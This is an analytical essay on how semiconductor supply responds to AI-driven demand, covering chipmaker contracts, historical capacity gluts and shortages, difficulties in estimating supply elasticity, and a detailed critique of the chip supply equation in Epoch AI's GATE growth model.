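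Nvidia's customers are in a weaker financial position. The company told investors in August that the leading AI developers were growing faster than their finances could support. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them, and expects customers that need its financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business next year. It has also promised some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue so that banks will lend to them. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI failed to pay its leases at a data center complex in Ohio. Those guarantees take effect only as each building is finished, starting in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia has paid nothing on them so far.

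Nvidia argues that its risk is limited because it can move the chips to other customers. That is true if one AI developer fails, but if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, Nvidia will have to pay its suppliers and honour its guarantees while its sales shrink.

### Do the contracts end boom and bust?

Memory makers have told investors that the contracts will keep cash coming in even if the AI boom ends. CNA quotes Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, who sees a risk that customers will renegotiate or abandon the contracts once supply is no longer tight. A customer bound to prices that give Micron record margins would have a strong reason to try. Micron could refuse and keep the deposit, but it has few very large customers, and the one it refused could place its next order with Samsung.

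If customers honor their contracts, a chipmaker's revenue would fall less in a bust. Suppose half of its sales have a price floor 40% below today's price, and the price of the rest falls by 80%. If volumes stay the same, its revenue drops by 60% instead of 80%. But the surplus remains, and customers that have to take more memory than they need will use up their stocks or resell the excess, which pushes down the price of memory sold without a floor.

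Contracts that get chipmakers to build sooner could also make gluts more common. With the deposit in the first example, the chipmaker builds when the chance of strong demand is between 44% and 67%, whereas without it the chipmaker would have waited. Between a third and just over half of those fabs would open when demand is weak. Customers may be right to accept more gluts in exchange for fewer shortages.

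Five years is also short compared with the life of a fab. If Micron had decided to build one in June 2026, when it announced the contracts, it would have sold the first chips in about September 2028 in Taiwan or February 2030 in the United States. Most of the contracts expire at the end of 2030, so they would have covered 27 months of output in Taiwan or 10 months in the United States. When they expire, many of the fabs that companies started during the shortage should be at or near full output, and customers will be free to buy from other suppliers.

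## How quickly and how reliably does chip supply respond?

Customers want long contracts because new supply is slow to arrive, and chipmakers want them because the demand may be gone by the time it does. Four measures help separate these two problems. The first two are the delay between a rise in prices and a rise in investment, and the delay between investment and output. The third is how much output has grown six months, two years and four years after prices rose, relative to the size of the price rise. The fourth is the error, or how far capacity exceeds or falls short of demand when the new capacity arrives.

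The table gives these measures for the episodes described so far. For the dot-com crash, Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's utilisation fell from 107% to 41% in the year to the third quarter of 2001. The Federal Reserve Board's *Industrial Capacity* (2015) shows that American chip capacity grew by 76% in the two years after the third quarter of 2000. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

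| Episode | Price signal to investment | Investment to output | Growth in supply | Capacity against demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1983–1986 | About a year | Up to about 2 years | Bits sold in the US up about a third in 1985 | Too much: American producers' gross loss reached 23% of sales |
| Memory, 1986–1988 | Cuts within about a year | – | – | Too little: spot prices roughly quadrupled |
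| Memory, 1993–1998 | 1–3 years | About 2 years | – | Too much: prices fell over 60% |
| All chips, 2000–2002 | – | – | US capacity up 76% in 2 years | Too much: TSMC 41% full |
| Memory, 2006–2009 | Under a year | – | Samsung's output up 31% in a year | Too much: losses of about $10 billion |
| Memory, 2016–2019 | – | – | – | Too much: prices fell through 2019 |
| All chips, 2020–2022 | Under a year | 2–4 years for new fabs | Wafer capacity up over 20% in 2 years, on the highest estimate | Too little until 2022, then too much at mature nodes |
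| Memory, 2020–2023 | – | – | – | Too much: two makers lost 22 trillion won |
| AI packaging, 2023–2025 | A few months | Under a year in existing buildings | 1.6–2 times after 6 months, 5.6 times after 21 months | Too little until early 2025 |
| Memory, 2025–2026 | A few months | About 2 years, planned | Bits shipped up about 4% in the third quarter of 2026 | Too little so far |

Chipmakers usually decide to invest within a year, so most of the delay comes afterwards. The main exception is 1993, when memory makers were still cautious after earlier losses. Even after a quick decision, chipmakers can take time to order tools. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that equipment sales would rise 23% that year, but its April outlook (SEMI, 2026) put the start of memory's new growth cycle in equipment spending in 2027–2029, which makes sense if makers have to build the cleanrooms first.

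Output growth at fixed intervals is the hardest of the four to measure. Packaging has the most complete record, but TSMC does not publish prices for it.

### Why output growth divided by price growth misleads

Supply elasticity measures how strongly supply responds to price, as the percentage change in quantity supplied for a 1% change in price over a stated period. Dividing the growth in output by the rise in price can give a misleading estimate of it.

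Libnanews' figures for Micron's average DRAM prices show what can go wrong. This example assumes that the industry's output of bits grew by 12% a year, the rate implied by recent gains in density and the SEMI capacity forecast in The Korea Herald. That forecast covers the years to 2030, so 12% is only a stand-in for actual growth, but holding growth constant shows how much depends on the price.

| Start year (all end in fiscal 2026) | Price rise | Growth in bits | Growth in bits ÷ price rise |
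|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 180% | 12% | 0.07 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 290% | 25% | 0.09 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 330% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 120% | 57% | 0.5 |

The elasticity is about seven times as high with the earliest starting date as with the latest. Some increase is reasonable, since makers have more time to respond over four years than over one. But most of the jump in the last row comes from starting before the slump of 2023 instead of during it. From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, the price falls while output grows, so the elasticity is negative. Because the changes are so large, the result also depends on the formula. Dividing logarithms, as economists usually do, gives 0.11 for the first row and almost 0.6 for the last.

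None of these numbers isolates how supply responds to price. Demand collapsed in 2022 and jumped in 2025, and each time the price moved long before capacity could. Much of the memory that makers sold in fiscal 2026 came from fabs and tools they had ordered before the price rose.

Technology causes a different problem, because a better process both raises output and lowers cost. American customers bought about a third more bits in 1985, while the price of a 256-kilobit chip fell by two-thirds in eight months. Dividing the change in volume by the change in price gives about −0.5, as if makers had produced more because prices had collapsed. Moure (2022), in *No Shortage of Profit*, finds a correlation of −0.91 between changes in the volume and the price of American chip output. He reads it as a sign that limits on production let companies charge more. But falling costs would produce the same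 pattern, and so would errors in the price index if statisticians calculate volume by dividing sales by that index.

Falling costs also make it hard to say what counts as a price rise. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) put the usual decline for DRAM at about 30% a year. If makers expected that decline, a price that stayed flat for two years would be about twice what they had planned for, and they might invest heavily even though no published price had risen.

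The choice of price also affects the calculation. One DDR5 chip cost 5.5 times as much in September 2026 as in October 2025, but worldwide DRAM revenue grew only 4.7-fold over roughly the same year. If every buyer had paid that much more, shipments would have fallen by about 15%. More likely, many buyers were still paying older contract prices. Published prices can also understate a shortage when makers ration chips. If they reserve supply for their largest customers, a small buyer may be unable to get any at the published price, and supply looks more responsive than it is.

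Properly estimating how chip supply responds to price requires an event that changes demand for chips without changing the cost of making them. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026) estimates the reverse for lithium, how demand responds to price, using the previous year's mining capacity to isolate price changes caused by supply. Mines take years to permit and build, so last year's capacity reflects decisions made before this year's demand shock. Investors may still have anticipated the demand, so the study also controls for GDP and a common trend. For chips, the release of ChatGPT might be a usable demand shock, since few chipmakers foresaw its effect on demand. But it is a single event, and packaging, which ran out first, has no public price.

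### What economists have estimated

There may be no published estimate of supply elasticity for semiconductors, and the closest econometric studies do not provide one. Of these, *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, by Zhuo and Tiew, probably has the best data. It combines quarterly records of investment at individual plants worldwide, from 1995 to 2015, with a sample of foundry orders from 2004 to 2015 that includes prices and quantities. In the model, buyers collect bids from foundries with free capacity. Zhuo and Tiew estimate the costs and preferences that best reproduce the prices, margins and utilisation in the data.

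Zhuo and Tiew's results mostly concern costs and profits. For instance, they find that an extra unit costs TSMC about 14% less to make than it costs the average manufacturer in Taiwan. Their model assumes that buyers need a fixed quantity of chips whatever the price, so it can't show how the market's total output responds to price. The plant records could show how soon firms invest after prices or utilisation rise, but Zhuo and Tiew use them to examine whether TSMC would have lost money by building one of its Taiwanese fabs in the United States. They also mention a 2024 model by Miao of how chipmakers choose technology over time, but it lets firms adjust their capacity freely in every period, so it leaves out the delay in adjusting capacity.

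Siebert and Zulehner, in *The Impact of Market Demand*, study DRAM makers but have no data on what each firm invested in each generation of chip. They infer it from the firms' behaviour, reasoning that a firm can survive only if it earns back what it spent. Their estimates cover research and development but not spending on fabs.

*Inventories, Demand Shocks Propagation and Amplification in Supply Chains* (2022) finds that, across many industries, output responds more strongly to shifts in final demand the further an industry is from the consumer. Each extra step adds about 17% of the average response. This pattern fits the bullwhip explanation, since chipmakers are several steps away from the people who buy phones and cars. The paper doesn't show whether the extra output came from new capacity or from heavier use of existing plants.

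### What the long series show

An industry programme called SICAS collected world chip capacity figures until it disbanded in 2011, and Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) said that no reliable global data had been available since. In the SICAS figures, capacity grew by about 11% a year, from about 1.31 million wafers a week in mid-2003 (Semiconductor Digest, *Fab utilization reaches four-year high in 2Q*) to 2.15 million in early 2008 (Semiconductor Digest, *SICAS*, 2008). It then shrank by a record 6% in 2009, according to an IC Insights bulletin carried by Electronics Media. The only earlier decline was in 2002.

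Capacity growth has since been slower and steadier. IC Insights (2022) put it between 4.0% and 8.5% a year from 2016 to 2021, while the number of wafers fabs started fell by 4.7% in 2019 and rose by 19.0% in 2021. Changes in utilisation therefore absorb most of the swings in demand. In 2021, fuller use of existing fabs must have provided slightly more of the growth in wafer starts than new capacity did. Such a large increase in utilisation is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's finding that fabs were already more than 90% full in 2020. IC Insights' figures imply an average closer to 86% that year.

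Growth in DRAM capacity has slowed far more. SEMI's *DRAM Capacity Rises from Slump; Sector Faces New Challenges* (2015) says capacity grew by 40 to 50% every year from 2003 to 2007, then contracted, and would not grow again until 2016, by about 3%. Part of the reason is that a fab moving to a newer process could make fewer wafers in the same cleanroom, 10 to 20% fewer according to SEMI. SEMI's forecast of 4.8% annual growth to 2030 is low compared with the early 2000s but not with the past decade.

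SEMI's forecasts suggest that the AI boom has so far changed what fabs make more than how many wafers they can process. In March 2023, before most chipmakers had reacted to the boom, SEMI (2023) forecast that fabs using 12-inch wafers would be able to process 9.6 million a month in 2026. Two years later, SEMI (2025) forecast growth of 7% a year to 11.1 million in 2028, which implies about 9.7 million in 2026. The forecast for 2026 had therefore hardly changed, although SEMI (2025) also expected leading-edge capacity to grow by 69% through 2028. These forecasts reflect the industry's plans rather than what it built.

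### How often was investment about right?

Six of the nine booms in the first table ended with too much capacity. The new fabs prompted by the pandemic shortage came too late, and mature-node foundries then had too much capacity. Packaging is the only completed case in which supply eventually came close to demand without a glut, and the outcome of the current memory shortage is still unknown. Chipmakers also cut investment too much after the busts of 1985 and 2023, and shortages followed within about three years.

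That is a poor record, but people remember these episodes because something went wrong. A fairer test is to take every period of high demand from a long series and see what happened next. One possible threshold for high demand is 90% utilisation, which Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008) described as the level that had historically signalled more investment in tools.

Two Federal Reserve series make the test possible for American plants. The Federal Reserve Board's *Industrial Capacity* (2026) covers chips and other electronic components every month since 1972, and its *Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives the share of that capacity in use, which has averaged about 79%. Utilisation reached 90% in seven separate periods. The last column of the table shows the industry's excess capacity when utilisation was lowest in the next four years, compared with the capacity needed to make the same output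 at average utilisation.

| First month at 90% | Capacity after 6 months | After 2 years | After 4 years | Lowest utilisation within 4 years | Excess at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | +9% | +17% | +57% | 60% | 32% |
| January 1980 | +6% | +26% | +66% | 78% | 1% |
| February 1984 | +11% | +41% | +74% | 68% | 17% |
| October 1994 | +17% | +150% | +510% | 72% | 9% |
| May 2000 | +23% | +99% | +163% | 59% | 34% |
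| June 2008 | −2% | +34% | +103% | 63% | 26% |
| May 2021 | +1% | +20% | +55% | 76% | 3% |

Four of the seven periods led to an excess of 17% or more, one to a moderate excess and two to almost none. Supply matched demand better than the famous episodes suggest, but large excesses were still slightly more common than small ones.

Some of those errors had little to do with investment. Between June 2008 and January 2009, capacity hardly changed while output fell 31%, so the financial crisis alone left plants underused. From May 2000 to November 2001, capacity grew by 81% and output by only 17%, which is much closer to what people usually mean by overbuilding. These figures don't track the number of chips or wafers, because the index measures real output and counts a better chip as more output. TSMC shipped 53% fewer wafers in the third quarter of 2001 than a year earlier, so the American industry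 was probably making fewer wafers too, with more computing power or memory on each.

High utilisation is also only a weak sign that capacity growth will speed up. Capacity grew faster in the two years after utilisation reached 90% than in the two years before in only three of the six periods that allow the comparison, those beginning in 1984, 1994 and 2021. In the other three, a recession or crash probably came before much of the new capacity was online.

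The test understates shortages. A fab can't run at much more than full capacity, so unmet demand raises prices and waiting times but hardly affects utilisation. In 2023, TSMC could meet only 80% of the demand for its packaging. Meeting all of it would have taken 25% more capacity, an error as large as most of the gluts in the table.

### The years nobody remembers

American plants ran at 90% or more of capacity in only 45 of the 650 months up to February 2026. The longest steady stretch lasted from June 1987 to February 1994. Capacity more than doubled in that time, but utilisation stayed between 78% and 83% every month, so supply grew about as fast as demand.

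Some slumps did not follow a well-known boom, so a history that covers only shortages and their aftermath would miss them. Utilisation fell below 70% from late 2012 to early 2014 and again in 2016, although it had not reached 90% since 2008.

Chip capacity was also tight worldwide in 2004 and 2010, which the American series does not show. SICAS put utilisation at 95.4% in the second quarter of 2004 and 95.6% in the second quarter of 2010, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%*. Utilisation was high in 2010 because wafer starts had risen 64% from their low in early 2009 while capacity was still recovering from the cuts.

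The 2004 shortage seems to have led to roughly the right amount of investment. Annual growth in world capacity rose from 7.5% to about 14% within two years, and Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported utilisation of 91%. Utilisation was still just under 90% in the third quarter of 2007, when Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported capacity growth of 16%.

But nearly every DRAM maker except Samsung was losing money by that summer. Memory makers often keep producing at a loss, so their profits are a better sign of overbuilding than their utilisation is.

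Averages across all chips also hide shortages. Memory buyers faced a severe shortage in 1988, in the middle of the quiet stretch in the American data. The same thing happened again in early 2026. American plants were using only 73% of their capacity in February, below their long-run average, yet Samsung reportedly doubled its contract prices for ordinary DRAM that quarter.

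## How do growth models of AI represent chip supply?

Chip capacity has sometimes kept pace with demand for years and sometimes exceeded it by a third. An economic model of AI has to replace this history with a rule for how many chips a given amount of spending buys. It needs the rule because it contains a feedback loop in which AI raises output, part of the extra output pays for more chips, and more chips let AI do more work. The supply rule therefore determines how fast the loop can run.

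Suppose the world's AI chips would cost $100 billion to replace at current prices and add $100 billion a year to output, all of which their owners spend on new chips. Each year 30% of the chips wear out. If the price of chips stays the same, the stock grows by 70% a year. If demand doubles the price, the stock grows by 20% a year. At four times the price, it shrinks by 5% a year because owners buy fewer chips than wear out.

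### The equation in GATE

*GATE* represents this loop in three linked parts. The first converts spending into computing power, the second converts computing power into automated tasks, and the third combines human and AI workers with ordinary capital to produce output. AI spending in the model can go toward buying chips, designing better chips or writing better software. Unlike better designs, better software also improves the chips already in use.

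Equation 7 in the paper gives the cost of expanding the compute stock:

I_Q = (Q / (χ · a_Q · H)) × ((a_Q · I_q · H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)

| Symbol | Meaning | Default (range) |
|---|---|---|
| I_Q | Total spending on new computing hardware per year | $200 billion at the start ($50–800 billion) |
| I_q | What the same hardware would cost if fast expansion did not raise its price | – |
| Q | The compute stock, in calculations per year | – |
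| H | Calculations per year that a dollar of new hardware can do | 10^18 at the start (10^17–10^19) |
| χ (chi) | The exponent, which sets how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion | 4 (3–5) |
| a_Q | The adjustment timescale; a longer one makes expansion at any given speed more expensive | 2 years (1–4) |

The difference between I_Q and I_q is the adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding quickly. In a second equation, the stock gains I_q × H each year, the computing power of the new hardware, and loses 30% of Q to depreciation.

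The cost of new hardware rises with the size of the additions relative to the existing stock. If x is the computing power added in a year divided by the stock, the default settings make new hardware cost ((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x times what it would cost without the adjustment cost. The table gives this multiple for several values of x, along with the cost of the last chip bought, which is higher than the average, and the average cost at the two ends of the settings' permitted ranges.

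| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after depreciation | Average cost, default | Cost of the last chip, default | Average cost, lowest settings | Average cost, highest settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 0 | 2.3 times | 4.1 times | 1.3 times | 8.4 times |
| 50% | +20% | 3.75 times | 8 times | 1.6 times | 24 times |
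| 100% | +70% | 10 times | 27 times | 2.3 times | 156 times |

In the opening example, the owners spent as much each year as their chips were worth. Under the default settings, that spending would buy new chips worth 37% of the stock. After depreciation, the stock would grow by about 7% a year instead of 70% and would take almost 11 years to double instead of just over one.

*GATE* has no chip prices, but the cost of the last chip can stand in for one. On that basis, the equation implies a supply elasticity of about 0.9 when additions are 30% of the stock, 0.7 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%. Buyers willing to pay 10% more for the last chip therefore immediately get roughly 5 to 9% more chips.

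The paper's example of the adjustment cost does not match Equation 7. According to the paper, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, investing an amount equal to the whole stock each year would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of about 27%, with the other 73% going into new hardware, so the 70% may be the share kept rather than the share lost. Epoch AI's online documentation repeats the 70% figure for ordinary capital, where the formula is identical at an exponent of 2. Under the default settings for chips, the loss is about 63%, much closer to 70%.

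### Where the numbers come from

Epoch bases the two-year timescale on VerWey's finding that fabs take about two years to build. In the equation, though, construction time makes rapid expansion more expensive but doesn't delay it, so a buyer who pays enough can have the chips immediately.

*GATE* also describes the timescale as showing how fast the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. A two-year timescale would put that limit at 50% a year, but the default settings already make hardware cost 3.75 times as much at that speed, mostly because of the exponent.

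The exponent has less evidence behind it. Economists often use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch chose a higher one for chips because making them depends on advanced machines and materials that are hard to scale up. The paper cites no estimate of how much higher it should be, whereas it bases the timescale for ordinary capital partly on a study of British data from 1970 to 2000. Within the ranges Epoch allows, the cost of doubling the stock in a year, before depreciation, varies from 2.3 to 156 times the normal cost.

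The depreciation rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 18,688 graphics processors and ran from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That implies a failure rate of 36% a year, though Epoch puts the rate at about 30%. Many of the replacements lasted longer than the originals. According to the paper, depreciation should also reflect how quickly chips become obsolete, but the Titan data measure only breakdowns.

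The starting stock also affects the cost, because the equation measures additions relative to it. The paper estimates that running AI systems initially uses hardware capable of 10^28 calculations a year. At the default efficiency, that hardware would cost only $10 billion, but Nvidia alone took in more than $100 billion from data-center processors in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. The figure is low partly because Epoch cut an estimate of the world's total computing power to a tenth, reasoning that AI could not use all of it.

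If the stock starts at 10^28, the default $200 billion of spending buys about $13 billion of hardware in the first year, and the rest goes to adjustment costs. With ten times the stock, the same spending would buy about $52 billion of hardware. The cost of growth in the first few simulated years may therefore depend as much on the starting stock as on the exponent.

### Fabs without factories

*GATE* counts spending on fabs as part of investment in compute, but it does not track fab capacity separately. Only the compute stock accumulates.

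In an earlier example, fabs made 6 million accelerators a year while the stock grew from 10 million to 34 million over four years. The fabs never expanded, so there was no reason for the cost of a chip to change. But under the default settings, an accelerator would cost 4.7 times the normal amount when the stock was 10 million and 1.7 times when it was 34 million, because the same output expands a small stock faster than a large one.

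Adjustment costs also make replacement expensive in the model. Keeping the chip stock constant means replacing 30% of it each year, at 2.3 times what the chips would otherwise cost. In reality, fabs that already make enough chips to replace the old ones don't need to expand.

The equation also treats better chip designs as if they strained the supply chain. Suppose buyers are adding computing power equal to 30% of the stock each year, and engineers double the computing power that each dollar of hardware provides. With the same budget, buyers could get twice as much if fabs could make the new chips as easily as the old ones. In the model they get only 44% more, because the adjustment cost rises with the growth rate of computing power. Much of that growth comes from better designs, so the adjustment cost represents more than the difficulty of building fabs.

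The largest omission from Equation 7 is the delay between spending money and receiving chips. Epoch solves the model in one-year steps for computational convenience, and the steps don't represent construction time. In the model, if buyers triple their spending this year, they start getting more chips this year, and if they cut it next year, no fab is left half-built or idle.

Epoch recognises part of this problem. It says that chip manufacturing capacity and electricity supply could both limit growth in ways its model's adjustment cost doesn't fully capture. It leaves both limits to future versions of the model and expects that including them could substantially change when and how widely companies use AI.

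The model has one hard limit on computing power, set by the heat that computers give off. The default limit is 2 × 10^38 calculations a year, about 20 billion times the starting amount, so it does not affect chip supply for a long time.

### A planner who knows the future

In the model, a single imaginary planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it spends on chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to make an average household as well off as possible over time, and values consumption a year from now about 5% less than consumption today. A program searches for the best plan over 160 years, of which users see the first 80.

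In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows how much computing power it will take to automate each task and how fast chips and software will improve. It can therefore start buying chips years before AI produces much, and it has a reason to do so because a larger stock makes later additions cheaper.

In *GATE*, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025, according to Epoch's announcement of the model. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch calls this unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task, when some tasks would also need robots.

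If the planner spent all of the $20 trillion on chips, 100 times the default $200 billion, the adjustment cost means it would get only about four or five times as many chips in the first year, depending on the starting stock. The planner still considers this worthwhile because the planner is certain that AI will eventually automate everything.

An optional add-on removes some of that certainty by giving the planner several possible paths for automation, five by default. One leads to full automation, and each of the others stops at a lower share of tasks. The paths are identical until one levels off, so at first the planner can't tell them apart. It assigns a probability to each and chooses the plan that is best on average.

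As AI systems grow, the planner rules out paths that have proved wrong. If the five paths stop at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tasks, and the planner thinks they are equally likely, the probability of full automation starts at 20%. It rises to 25% once AI has automated more than 20% of tasks, which rules out the first path, and then to 33%, 50% and 100% as AI passes 40%, 60% and 80%. The planner invests more cautiously at first, since it might be buying chips for an AI that never becomes much more useful.

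But the add-on can't produce a bust, because Epoch requires the true path to end in full automation. Everything the planner learns is therefore good news. It may build too little, but demand never falls below the lowest outcome it considered possible. The planner is also uncertain only about what AI can do. The model has no rival firms whose orders the planner could overlook and no customers who order twice what they need.

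Another add-on lowers the benefit the planner expects from research, since a company that develops a better chip or algorithm loses some of the gains to others who copy it. This reduces research spending but doesn't change the supply rule for chips.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates an economy with uncertainty, lower returns to research and workers who cannot change jobs. Even with all three, world output grows by 12% a year, about four times the recent average, when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Very fast growth in these simulations therefore doesn't depend on perfect foresight, although they still include no construction delay.

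Epoch AI warns against treating these numbers as its forecasts. It considers the model useful for seeing how the parts of the economy interact, but much less reliable for estimating quantities. The search for the best plan can also go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether it still appears.

### What reviewers said about investment

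Some of the sharpest criticism concerns the planner. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of its default result, that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, at around one in a thousand. Benzell also reports that the most pessimistic settings he could enter still gave 10% growth in 2030.

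Benzell objects that one rational investor can't represent a world in which countries disagree about where to produce things and companies race each other. Several AI companies train similar systems at the same time, so they use much of their computing power to repeat one another's work. He would divide the model's training figures by five because there are five leading companies. He accepts that this might delay progress by only a year, since computing power grows quickly.

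Fradkin suspects that underinvestment is the larger error. Companies that develop a technology with many uses usually capture only a small part of its benefits, so they tend to invest less than would be best for society. Neither economist claims to have measured whether this effect is stronger than that of a race, which pushes investment up.

They also disagree with Epoch about how much detail the computing part of the model needs. Fradkin thinks it contains so many assumptions about the shape of equations that he would have preferred a single elasticity linking investment to computing power. That would make the supply assumption easier to see and to compare with data. The elasticity would still need to specify a time period, because chip supply responds so differently over six months than over four years.

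An outside reviewer, whose comments Epoch AI published, likes the model but calls some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wants a clearer explanation of the formula. The reviewer defends the use of a planner because companies acting separately in complete, competitive markets would make the same investments, apart from research whose benefits spill over to others. Still, the reviewer thinks Epoch should, and easily could, add taxes, subsidies and other distortions to investment. For example, companies may overinvest early because they expect the winner to dominate the market.

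Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, asks whether advanced AI could speed up the construction of fabs. The equation largely excludes this possibility because its exponent and timescale stay constant throughout a simulation, however capable AI becomes. AI can make the world rich enough to afford more chips, and users can choose a lower adjustment cost at the start. But AI that designs a fab in a week, or robots that build one in six months, would not reduce the cost of rapid expansion during the simulation. Greenblatt considers the model's general neglect of superhuman performance a fatal flaw.

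### Other ways to write the rule

AI systems in Epoch's *GATE* model can automate more difficult tasks when they are trained with more computing power, as in Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model. Greenblatt thinks *GATE* shows how AI earns money that then pays for more fabs better than Davidson's model and simpler ones by Daniel Kokotajlo do. On that view, *GATE* represents demand for chips better than the earlier models but still leaves out the fabs themselves.

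A modeller can slow the growth of computing power with a rising cost, a cap on the growth of chip output, or a wait for new fabs. In an invented example, the stock starts at 100 chips, fabs make 50 chips a year, and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Buyers then triple their spending and keep it at that level. The table shows the stock at the end of each year under three rules, and its first row shows the stock without the extra spending.

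| Supply rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 50 a year | 120 | 134 | 144 | 151 |
| Rising cost, as in *GATE*'s defaults | 150 | 207 | 268 | 328 |
| Output can grow by at most 30% a year | 135 | 179 | 235 | 307 |
| New fabs take two years, then output triples | 120 | 134 | 244 | 321 |

After two years, the rising-cost rule gives over 50% more computing power than the rule with a delay, but after four years the three rules give almost the same amount. Ignoring construction time may therefore matter little in a model that runs for decades, but it could make a forecast for the next two years badly wrong.

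The rules' results differ more if buyers cut spending back to its original level at the start of year 3. With a rising cost, buyers purchase about 72 chips that year and no capacity is wasted. With a delay, new fabs open just as demand falls, so the industry can make 150 chips a year when buyers want far fewer.

| Rule | Delay | Growth cap | Rising cost | Foresight | Possibility of a glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
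| *GATE*, standard version | None | Only the distant heat limit | Yes, steeply | Perfect | None |
| *GATE* with uncertainty | None | Only the distant heat limit | Yes, steeply | Planner doesn't know how far automation will go | None, because AI always reaches full automation |
| Cap on output growth | None | Yes | No | Not needed | Only if the model also tracks capacity that buyers leave unused |
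| Two-year delay | Two years | None | No | Firms have to guess future demand | Yes, if demand falls before the fabs open |

In Kalouptsidi's shipping model, the delivery delay gets longer when orders rise. A growth model with a similar rule for chips would need to track the stock of fabs, the stock of computing power and the fabs under construction. It would also need separate investors who could misjudge one another's plans, instead of a single planner.

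## Do the models assume too smooth a response?

A supply rule is too smooth if it lets computing power grow too fast, ignores construction time, rules out gluts, or assumes that investors know the future. *GATE* does the last three. But it limits the speed of growth too much, because its default settings make rapid growth far more expensive than it was from 2023 to 2025.

### Growth was faster and cheaper than the rule allows

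If the compute stock doubles every year while 30% of it wears out, and buyers spread their purchases over the year, they buy new hardware at a rate of about 100% of the existing stock per year. At that rate, the model's default adjustment cost makes hardware 10 times as expensive.

The actual stock grew faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, and that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of the year. About 13 million of those must have been added that year. The table shows the cost of such growth under the rule. The yearly-step rows compare a year's purchases with the stock at the start of the year, as the model does.

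| Growth of the stock | Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple, default settings | Cost multiple, lowest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling with 30% wear, purchases spread over the year | 99% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Doubling with 30% wear, yearly steps | 130% | 16 | 2.9 |
| Tripling as in 2025, no wear, purchases spread over the year | 110% | 12 | 2.5 |
| Tripling as in 2025, no wear, yearly steps | 200% | 39 | 4.3 |

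*GATE* prices an H100 at about $30,000, so 13 million of them would cost about $400 billion without the adjustment cost, and between $5 trillion and $16 trillion under the default settings. Actual spending was far lower. Epoch AI expected all capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year only in 2026.

A weakness of this comparison is that nobody can observe the price without the adjustment cost. The model uses the H100's market price, but customers paid that price during a shortage, so it probably already includes some scarcity premium. Epoch AI's cost figures also mostly measure what customers paid, not what the chips cost to make. Nvidia's gross margin of a little over 70% means it charges roughly 3.6 times its production cost. If the entire margin were a scarcity premium, the lowest settings would fit the data quite well, but the defaults would still be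 at least three times too strict. Some of the margin surely pays for chip design or reflects weak competition, so the true gap is larger.

Better chip designs don't fully explain the gap either. The stock of Nvidia dies, counting only chips sold since 2023, grew 2.5-fold in 2025. Under the default rule, growth that fast would cost 9 to 21 times the normal amount. The usual measure of computing power, 8-bit calculations per second, may also understate growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that measure rose 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, rose 4.6-fold.

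### Why growth was so cheap

The equation compares new AI chips with the AI chips already in use, but how hard the new chips are to make depends on how much of the whole chip industry's capacity they need. In 2025, AI chips needed only about 12% of advanced logic wafers.

Suppose that when the price of wafers rises by 10%, fabs make 1% more of them and everyone except AI companies buys 5% fewer. The table shows how many more wafers AI companies get if total production starts at 100.

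| Wafers AI companies start with | Extra wafers from fabs | Wafers other buyers give up | Increase in AI's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 4.4 | 45% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7% |

As AI's share of wafers grows, the supply elasticity that AI companies face falls from 4.5 to 0.7 and then to less than 0.2, even though fabs and other buyers respond in the same way each time. The default settings in *GATE* imply an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.9. If the invented responses used here are roughly right, that range would fit an industry in which AI already uses about half of the wafers.

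Taking wafers from other customers explains only part of the cheap growth. If Nvidia's share of wafers had not grown in 2025, the computing power it sold would still have risen about 2.2-fold instead of 2.9-fold. Much of that 2.2-fold rise came from better chips and from fabs that TSMC had started building before ChatGPT's release.

None of these sources is a new fab built for AI, so a modeller who set the cost rule to match 2023–2025 would make later growth look too easy. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips already take over 90% of CoWoS and HBM, and if their use of logic wafers keeps doubling, they could need almost half of those wafers by about 2028. The default settings that were much too strict for 2025 might then be roughly right, or even too lenient.

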